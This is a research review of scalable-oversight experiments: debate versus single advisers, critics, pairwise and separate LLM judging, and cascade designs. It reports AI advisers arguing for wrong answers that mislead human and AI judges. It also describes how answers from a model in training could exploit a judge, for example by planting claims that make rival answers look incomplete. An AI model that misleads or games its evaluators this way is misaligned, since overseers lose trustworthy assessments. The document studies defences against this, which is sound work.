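Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and debate beat consultancy across them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate usually helped when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, although the judge did better still if it read the article itself. On text questions without a hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly as a judge but didn't clearly help Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from passing evidence to a judge that lacked it.

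### Four ways to hear the advisers

Going from one adviser to a debate changes several things at once. The judge hears a case for both answers, reads the two cases together, and sees each side respond to the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these changes by testing four conditions:

1. One adviser argues for one answer, and the judge estimates the chance that it is right.
2. Two advisers argue for opposite answers. The judge reads each one separately, and the researchers average its two estimates.
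3. The judge reads the same two advisers in one prompt and gives a single estimate.
4. Two debaters give opening speeches, read each other's, and then give a second speech. The judge reads all four speeches.

The advisers and debaters were versions of Llama-3-8B, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. The experiment used 433 questions about stories, which the table also splits by difficulty. A question counted as easier if an early version of the debater chose the right answer by itself, as it did for 66% of them.

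| What the judge read | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two advisers separately, averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| The same two advisers together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Weighting the last two columns by the number of questions gives slightly more precise totals of 67.8%, 72.4%, 75.3% and 76.8%. Adding a second adviser raises accuracy by 4.6 points, showing the two together adds 2.9, and replacing them with debaters adds 1.5. Showing the advisers together therefore accounts for about a third of the nine-point difference between one adviser and a debate.

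### What a second adviser adds

Averaging two separate estimates removes a judge's bias towards agreeing with an adviser, if the bias is equal for both advisers. Suppose the judge gives the honest adviser an 80% chance of being right and the dishonest one 60%. If it hears only one of them, it believes that adviser and is right half the time. But the dishonest adviser's 60% leaves a 40% chance for the right answer. Averaging that with the honest adviser's 80% gives the right answer a 60% chance, so the judge chooses correctly.

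In this experiment, the judge's tendency to agree with the adviser probably explains only part of the 4.6 points. GPT-4-Turbo originally agreed with the adviser 72% of the time, but after its training as a judge, it sided with even the most practised advisers only about half the time. The second adviser also brings new evidence. If the story contains a decisive passage, the honest adviser will probably quote it, while a judge that hears only the dishonest adviser has to guess from the weakness of that adviser's case that better evidence exists. A second adviser would probably help an untrained judge more, because an untrained judge agrees more readily.

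### What reading them together adds

The next step matches a developer's choice between having an AI judge score candidates separately and having it compare them in pairs. The speeches are identical in the two conditions, so the 2.9-point difference can't come from extra evidence. It can't come from ties on a coarse scale either, because the researchers took the judge's estimates from the probabilities it gave to each name. The difference may arise because the judge weighs one argument directly against the other, or because it makes the same error about both and the errors cancel.

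The 2.9-point gain is close to what Wang and colleagues found in their tests, where GPT-4o did two to three points better with pairs than with separate mean scores. The tasks were very different, so the similar results make a small real benefit more plausible. The estimate is still rough because 2.9 points is only about 13 questions out of 433, although the researchers averaged the results over several stages of the advisers' training.

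The two advisers' speeches were also more useful to the judge together than two ordinary answers would be. Neither adviser saw the other's speeches, but each knew the opposing answer and had been instructed to criticize it, so the judge read two texts that already disagreed about the same point.

### Do the replies matter?

The last 1.5 points could come from rebuttal, training, or both. Only the debaters could answer each other, but they were also trained differently from the advisers. Arnesen and colleagues rewarded the advisers for persuading a judge without an opponent and the debaters for winning against one.

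One experiment tested the effect of training by limiting everyone to one speech. Nobody could reply, so a debate and a pair of advisers looked the same to the judge. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start of training, but more accurate with the debaters in the second half. It was also as accurate after one-speech debates as after two-speech debates. Most of the last step therefore probably comes from training, though replies may have contributed to the 3.7-point step on the harder questions.

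After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The advisers quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The debaters' success also carried over better to a judge they hadn't trained with. Their win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the advisers. Training against an opponent seems to encourage arguments that inform the judge, even if the opponent's replies add little when the judge reads the transcript.

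Khan et al. and Kenton et al. also found that extra rounds didn't make judges more accurate. Rebuttal may still help, since most of these debaters were models from 2024 or earlier and may have been poor at it. But newer models have shown the same pattern in a different kind of debate.

### A critic that examines the answer

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the participants argue for what they believe. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The judge can see the whole problem in both cases, so the critic can help only by pointing out something the judge might have missed.

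The problems came from competitive programming and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles where the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. The researchers measured performance by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones. If three-quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43 (43 points).

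The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict, according to a review of its written reasoning.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Gain from the critic, points | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
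| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains were statistically clear, and the other two results were indistinguishable from zero. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, so the successful pairings gained roughly 7 to 16 points. In all three, the critic helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

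In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judges checked less when a critic was present, and summarized the critic's claims instead of testing them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if the judge verifies its claims and the critic is better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions. But in their data, every pairing met both conditions or neither. The critics in the unsuccessful pairings were no better than their judges, so careful checking might not have helped there either. Five pairings are too few to show how much each condition matters.

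A critic helps a stronger judge less. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge in the first pairing with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the proposer and critic, the judge's macro-F1 without a critic rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score with a critic stayed at about 0.84. The gain from the critic shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find most of the errors itself.

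Rebuttals again made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's initial view. Nearly all the benefit came from one independent assessment of the solution.

### A second solution is not a critique

A critic also gives the judge more text and uses more computation, so Elasky and colleagues tested whether a second solution would work as well as a critic. Two models each solved a programming problem and defended their own solution without seeing the other's. The judge received both cases and gave a verdict on each solution.

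| Proposers | Judge | Macro-F1 with one case | Macro-F1 with two cases | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.695 | 0.717 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.638 | −5.6 |

The larger judge's small improvement could easily be chance (p = 0.24), but the smaller judge clearly did worse (p = 0.003). A critic had added 14.0 points for the larger judge with the original prompt, so the extra text alone doesn't explain that gain.

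In the two-adviser condition of Arnesen and colleagues, the advisers defended opposite answers, so at least one had to be wrong. Here, both solutions could be right or both wrong, and neither model knew what the other had written, which makes the test closer to ordinary joint presentation. The result is still preliminary and covers only one kind of problem. In the pairing with the smaller judge, a critic didn't help either.

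### Human judges and claims about COVID-19

Most people already have opinions about the questions they judge, unlike a judge reading about an unfamiliar story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants had mainstream views on the disease and half had sceptical ones. Each person first said whether a claim was true, then spent three rounds questioning either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser, and then answered again. The models had scientific sources they could cite.

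| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

People judged correctly about ten percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. The difference was clear among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics it was smaller and could be due to chance.

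A single adviser could move people toward the right answer or away from it. People who started with the wrong answer ended up right 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one. People who started with the right answer stayed right only 49% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Debate, in which people heard both sides, prevented many of these switches from right to wrong. Among people with mainstream views, they switched from right to wrong in 23% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

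The ten-point difference matches what Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found with human judges, and is close to the nine points Arnesen and colleagues found with an AI judge. None of the three experiments with people tested two advisers without a debate, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from seeing both cases together. If the gain divides as it did for the AI judge, seeing both cases together accounts for about three points.

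AI judges in this experiment were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report 69.8% accuracy after debate for GPT-4o and 70.7% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 19 points lower after consultancy. But a large lead over consultancy may only mean that a single adviser misled the judge. Testing whether debate helps also requires measuring how well the judge does without advice.

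### Judges that get worse after a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer before and after they heard either a debate or a single adviser. The debates covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides, in three speeches of at most 100 words each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after hearing a single adviser. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, which makes the final nine-point gap less convincing than the improvement itself.

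The AI judges usually knew the right answer before the debate began, and the results varied widely.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically clear. Gemma, a small open model, ended up about as accurate as a coin flip. It seems to have stopped relying on its own knowledge without being able to tell the better argument from the worse one. In the story experiments, a judge could look for genuine quotations. Here, the debaters had no special source to quote, so an accurate claim and an invented one could look equally convincing to a weak judge.

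Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a true or false belief about the general topic in advance. After hearing both sides, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards the answer it already favoured. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it started with a true one. A single adviser had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 11% to 21% for judges with a false belief and lowering it from 92% to 75% for those with a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often after debates, with the rate rising from 3.5% to 20.2%. An instruction to hold a belief may not work like a real belief, so these results are better evidence of how judges follow a prompt than of what they would do unprompted.

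### When the judge already knows the model's answer

In practice, a judge often knows which answer the model prefers and that the model is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) recreated this situation with 192 people and difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each person discussed four questions with an AI model whose answer was right for three of them. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

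Those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they improved over the conversation. Neither group beat the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. However, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, but Recchia and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges.

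Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. On average, a person who began undecided would have moved to about 74% confidence in the model's answer after reading both arguments, and to about 83% without them. Lower deference helps when the model is wrong but can reduce accuracy when it is right, as happened with the AI judges of Kenton and colleagues. Its value depends on how often the model errs and how serious those errors are. A developer looking for rare but serious mistakes might prefer lower deference even if average accuracy stayed the same.

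A second experiment tested whether telling people what to check would help them. All 106 participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of things to look into, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

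### What carries over to ordinary answers

These experiments suggest that a second text improves a judgment when it contains evidence about the first that the judge can check. A genuine quotation is one example. Another is an input on which a program fails, because the judge can follow the program's steps and see the wrong result. The judge also has to check the evidence. If it simply trusts the second text, a confident mistake can harm the judgment as much as a correct objection can improve it.

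An ordinary candidate rarely contains such evidence by design, because its author hasn't seen the other answer and can't point out its mistakes. It is more like one of the two independent programming solutions than like the critic. It may still expose an error in the other answer by accident, as the worked answer to the cube question does.

How often this happens probably depends on the task. Two worked solutions to the same problem must agree at every step they share, so the judge can check wherever they differ. Two summaries of an article may disagree about a date, which the judge can check in the article. But two blog posts about Hawaii can describe different beaches without contradicting each other, and then neither gives the judge a reason to think less of the other. The judge may still find it easier to choose between the posts side by side, but it learns nothing about either one that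 it couldn't have learned by reading that post alone.

When two answers conflict, the judge still has to work out which one is wrong. A weak judge may see that only one program sorts a list before searching it, but not know whether the sorting is necessary. A critic could give the judge a short list on which the program that doesn't sort fails. The judge would then only have to trace a few steps, which is much easier than deciding in general which program is correct.

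## Designs that combine separate and joint judging

An evaluator can have the judge read each answer alone for part of the work and see the answers together for the rest, so that the judge compares them only where comparison is likely to help.

### Analysing separately, then comparing

Jeong and colleagues found that misleading answers fool pairwise judges more easily than separate judges, and designed a method called PRePair to get the benefits of both approaches. For each pair, the judge first analyzes the two answers in separate calls, seeing only the instruction and one answer each time. In a third call, it compares the answers with both analyses in the prompt. Neither analysis can depend on the other answer, because that answer wasn't in the prompt when the judge wrote it.

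PRePair was tested on LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse answer tends to look better. A second version was also tested, in which the judge analyzes each answer in the same style but can see both answers.

| Judge | Separate scores | Plain comparison | Analyses with both in view | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 40.8% | 43.3% | 53.6% |
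| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4% | 48.6% | 61.4% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

PRePair beat plain comparison by 11 points on average. The gain was 10 points or more for the four weaker judges, 3 points for GPT-4, and one pair out of 319 for GPT-4o. When judges wrote their analyses with both answers in view, they gained less than 3 points over plain comparison, except for Llama, whose figures on this test are doubtful. So most of PRePair's gain seems to come from reading the answers separately rather than from writing more before the verdict.

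However, PRePair did not beat separate scoring with the strongest judges. It got six fewer pairs right with GPT-4, five fewer with GPT-4o, and the same number with GPT-4o-mini. If all pairs were like these, an evaluator with a strong judge could skip the comparison.

The case for PRePair therefore depends on its results on ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, it beat separate scoring by 2 to 17 points, although the separate scores were whole numbers that often tied. Plain comparison is a fairer baseline, and PRePair was within a point of it for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but about 3 points worse for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.

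Switching from standard pairwise comparison to PRePair improves overall accuracy only when enough of the pairs are misleading. With GPT-4o-mini, PRePair raises accuracy by 10 points on misleading pairs and lowers it by 3 on ordinary ones, so the switch helps if more than about 24% of pairs are misleading. With GPT-4, the share has to be above about 45%.

A similar effect may be possible with less computation. When GPT-3.5 wrote criteria for the particular instruction before comparing the answers, it was right on 53.9% of the misleading pairs, almost the same as with PRePair. Using both methods raised this to 58.3%. Perhaps a weak judge mainly needs a step that refocuses it on the instruction, and a separate analysis is one such step.

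PRePair triples the number of calls for a single pair, but it adds few calls when ranking many answers because the judge can reuse each analysis. Comparing 20 answers in both orders takes 380 comparisons, and PRePair adds only 20 analyses, though it also makes each comparison's prompt longer. The judge still reaches its final verdict by comparing the answers together, so the verdict can depend on their order or polish, and verdicts across pairs can form cycles.

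### Training on pairs, judging alone

Another option is to train the judge on comparisons but have it score each answer separately. A classic reward model does this, but it returns only a number. Several newer methods train a language model to write an assessment of an answer before scoring that answer. The training uses only pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one.

In IRPM, Song and colleagues have the judge score each answer in a pair four times without seeing the other. Suppose the preferred answer gets 7, 8, 6 and 8, and the other gets 6, 7, 5 and 8. The averages are 7.25 and 6.5. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward of +1 if it is above 6.5 and −1 otherwise, so only the 6 earns −1. A score for the other answer earns +1 if it is below 7.25, so only the 8 earns −1. Training then makes the judge more likely to produce the assessments that led to scores earning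 +1. When the label says that one answer is much better, a score must be on the correct side of the other answer's average by more than a point to earn +1.

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, use nearly the same rule, but their judge also works from criteria written for each prompt, alongside a fixed set. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, reward two separate scores together if they put the answers in the right order. All three papers allow a comparison with pairwise judges of the same size:

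| Judge | Test | Separate | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRPM, 32 billion parameters | RM-Bench | 79.6% | 84.3% |
| IRPM, 32 billion parameters | JudgeBench | 74.6% | 71.1% |
| PaTaRM, 8 billion | RewardBench | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| PaTaRM, 14 billion | RewardBench | 87.2% | 89.7% |
| J1, 70 billion | Preference Proxy Evaluations | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| J1, 32 billion | Preference Proxy Evaluations | 75.8% | 74.4% |
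| J1, 32 billion, trained on both formats | Preference Proxy Evaluations | 75.9% | 76.5% |

The IRPM rows compare two models trained on the same 21,000 pairs. Their averages over the two tests are almost equal, at 77.1% and 77.7%, but the pairwise judge did better on RM-Bench, which is surprising because that test partly measures whether a judge can resist the influence of style. The separate judge's lead on JudgeBench is about 12 of 350 pairs and could be chance.

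The PaTaRM rows come from the same model, which learned only to score single answers. Showing it both answers still raised its accuracy by about 2.5 points. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where the smaller model went from 87.8% to 95.1%. It also improved on the difficult chat questions, from 74.3% to 77.1%, whereas several older judges did worse on these when shown both answers. A judge that has learned to check one answer against explicit criteria may be less easily distracted by a second.

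Whether J1's separate or pairwise judges are more accurate depends on how one counts ties and verdicts that change with the order of the candidates. Whitehouse and colleagues count a pairwise verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders, and they appear to count tied separate scores as errors. On that measure, the separate judges lead by about 4 points. They also report accuracy in a single order, on which the pairwise judges lead, but that measure gives no credit for ties, which the separate judges produce on 10% to 14% of pairs. The table instead gives half credit for a tie and averages the two orders, which puts the two formats within 1.5 points of each other.

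A separate judge can also improve by scoring each answer more than once. Averaging eight scores per answer raised IRPM's accuracy over four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4% and reduced ties from 8.2% to 0.5%. Song and colleagues list 81.8% for J1 as a pairwise judge, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because J1's JudgeBench result required the right verdict in both orders, while IRPM got half credit for ties. On the other three benchmarks, J1 leads by nearly 3 points.

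Accuracy on labelled pairs doesn't fully capture how useful a scorer is. Jian and colleagues trained a classic reward model on the same data as the 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM, and it scored higher on RewardBench, 86.3% to 84.3%. But when they used each to pick the best of eight answers from the small model Qwen3-4B, the classic reward model raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 14.2% to 14.7%, while PaTaRM raised it to 20.0%.

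Judging with this design takes one call per answer. When used to train another model, IRPM needed 8 judge calls per prompt, while a pairwise method needed 32. Candidates don't affect each other's scores, but the scorer can still learn any style preferences in the training labels.

As with a classic reward model, training a judge on the order of answers doesn't determine the absolute level of its scores. The judge's prompt describes what each score means, but the judge isn't rewarded for following that description. Song and colleagues describe IRPM's scores as calibrated and comparable across candidate sets, but when they explain why the method works, they argue only that it encourages consistent rankings of answers to the same prompt.

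A judge needs examples of answers that pass and fail to learn a pass mark. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) starts from such examples and adds pairs that show what makes an answer pass or fail. For each labelled answer, one model writes a version that is as similar as possible but should get the opposite label, for instance by adding an invented fact to an answer that had none. A second model compares the two answers in both orders, and the pair goes into the training set only if that model gives the expected verdict both times. Qwen3-8B then trains on the single answers and the pairs together, but judges only single answers when in use.

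Over six pass-or-fail criteria, the average macro-F1 was 74.5 before training, 75.9 after training on pairs alone, 87.9 after training on single answers alone, and 90.4 after training on both. Training on pairs thus helped very little by itself but added 2.5 points when combined with training on single answers, though some of that gain may come from having more training data. The best untrained model in the study, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 78.6, so even a capable general model may set a different pass mark from the evaluator's. Zangooei and colleagues didn't test a judge that sees two answers, so their results don't show which format is more accurate.

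### Comparing only the leaders

Scoring 20 answers separately takes 20 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 380. A cascade scores all 20 separately and then compares only the best five in both orders, which takes 20 + 5 × 4 = 40 calls.

The first round, in which the judge scores each candidate separately, can eliminate the best one. Suppose the best of 20 programs is short and has no explanation, and the judge gives it a 7. Five longer programs share a subtle bug, but each gets an 8 and goes through. The judge might easily have spotted the bug by comparing them with the short program, because they give different results for the same input, but the short program is already out.

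The table gives an idea of how often each method finds the best of 20 answers when the other 19 are equally good. It uses the noise levels from the earlier worked example, where errors have a standard deviation of 1 for separate scores and 0.7 for comparisons. In the knockout, the judge compares answers in pairs and the loser drops out. Each comparison uses two calls, one for each order of the answers, but counts as a single verdict.

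| Method | Calls | Best answer leads by 0.5 | Best answer leads by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores only | 20 | 12% | 56% |
| Knockout | 38 | 30% | 99% |
| Separate scores, then the best five compared | 40 | 24% | 89% |
| All pairs | 380 | about 70% | nearly 100% |

When the best answer leads by half a point, it reaches the final five only 42% of the time. Letting ten answers through raises this to 68% but also raises the total to 110 calls. When the best answer leads by two points, it reaches the final 89% of the time and almost always wins there, so nearly all the failures happen in the first round. Whole-number scores would make that round less reliable by producing ties at the cut-off, which is a good reason to use the mean of the judge's score distribution instead.

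The knockout does better than the cascade here because the example assumes that comparisons are more precise than scores and have no bias. If some answers are misleading, the cascade could easily do better. Suppose the judge always prefers a polished but wrong answer to the best one. The knockout then eliminates the best answer as soon as the two meet, but in the cascade's final of five, the best answer could lose that comparison and still win the most overall. Separate scoring in the first round might also have removed the polished answer.

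Most evidence on these shortcuts comes from related tasks. In search experiments by Clavié and colleagues, keeping only the top 20 passages for the joint stage lowered the ranking score, though the loss may differ when the candidates are good answers to one question.

Song and colleagues describe two training methods, one that runs a knockout among the rollouts and another that compares each rollout with a randomly chosen reference. They note that the work on the second method did not measure the loss from using a single reference. The experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues suggests that this loss matters, since a random pivot gave worse results than comparing all pairs. None of these results gives the accuracy of the 40-call cascade, so an evaluator should check it on a small sample by comparing all pairs and counting how often the winner failed to reach the cascade's final.

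In a cascade, the 15 answers that drop out can't affect how the judge reads the five finalists, but each finalist can still affect how the judge reads the others. The finalists' ranking can also depend on which answers reach the final, because each answer's number of wins depends on its opponents.

### Rating before and after seeing other answers

Guerra and colleagues compared a judge's blind and informed ratings of the same answer and found that the rating can change when the judge sees other responses. They suggest that future judges could rate an answer blind first, then report whether the added context changes the rating. This resembles clinical trials, where the people who assess patients often don't know which treatment each patient received.

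An evaluator could use the record to tell whether seeing the other answers improved a rating or distorted it. In the cube example, if the wrong answer of 144 drops from 8 to 2 and the judge points to the multiplication, the evaluator should keep the second rating. If the correct answer of 96 drops from 9 to 7 only because it looks sparse next to a polished paragraph, the evaluator should keep the 9. If the system recorded only the second rating, the evaluator couldn't tell these cases apart.

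An answer's separate and joint ratings should come from different conversations, so that the first can't anchor the second. An evaluator also needs to know how much ratings vary by chance. If each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, two ratings of the same answer differ by a point or more 48% of the time even when the context has no effect. Averaging four ratings of each kind reduces this to 16%.

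Guerra and colleagues propose the procedure as a form of disclosure, and their experiment doesn't test whether recording both ratings improves final decisions. The debate study by Carro and colleagues comes close to such a test. In it, one small judge became much less accurate after hearing both sides, so the later verdict isn't always better. An evaluator needs some answers of known quality to find out which verdict to trust from a given judge.

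Rating 20 answers alone, and then rating each again next to a strong rival, takes 40 calls before any repeats. The rival can influence only the second rating, and the evaluator can see how much it differs from the first.

### Choosing a design for the task

If a program, a source document or a reference answer can settle whether an answer is correct, the judge should use it to check each answer separately. The judge can then compare the correct answers, for example to find the clearest.

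Without such a check, the gap in quality between the answers matters more. Large gaps show up in separate scores, so a few ratings of each answer may be enough. If rating errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the judge rates each answer four times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.7. A gap of two points is then unlikely to be noise, and the evaluator can use comparisons only for smaller gaps. Polish is most likely to decide the verdict when the answers are close, so the judge should analyse each answer separately first or be able to declare a tie.

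Developers need to be more careful when whoever wrote the answers has a reason to exploit the judge, or when the answers come from a model in training. Under separate scoring, an answer can't gain by making its rivals look worse. A sentence such as "any answer without a full derivation is incomplete" could hurt a short rival in a comparison, but it can't affect the rival's score if that is given in a separate call. It might still raise the answer's own score. The results on LLMBar-Adversarial favour separate scoring or PRePair in these cases, but that test set is fixed, and its answers weren't optimised against each judge. Developers should therefore also have people, or a different judge that wasn't used in training, check a sample of the highest-scoring answers.

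Some decisions need an absolute threshold, such as whether an agent's next step is safe or whether to send an answer to a user at all. A comparison isn't enough for these decisions, because the better of two answers may still be unacceptable. If one program crashes on empty lists and another crashes on every input, a pairwise judge should prefer the first, but neither is ready to use. A high win rate isn't enough either, since the other candidates may just have been bad.

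The simplest design is to score each answer separately, then compare only those that reach a pass mark. If none do, the system can generate new answers or ask a person. The evaluator should set the pass mark using labelled answers to many different prompts, because a judge that ranks the answers to each prompt well may still be stricter on some prompts than others. If separate scores are too coarse, the judge can compare each candidate with a fixed answer that only just meets the standard. The result then doesn't depend on the other candidates, although the judge may still prefer a polished answer that fails to a plain one that passes.
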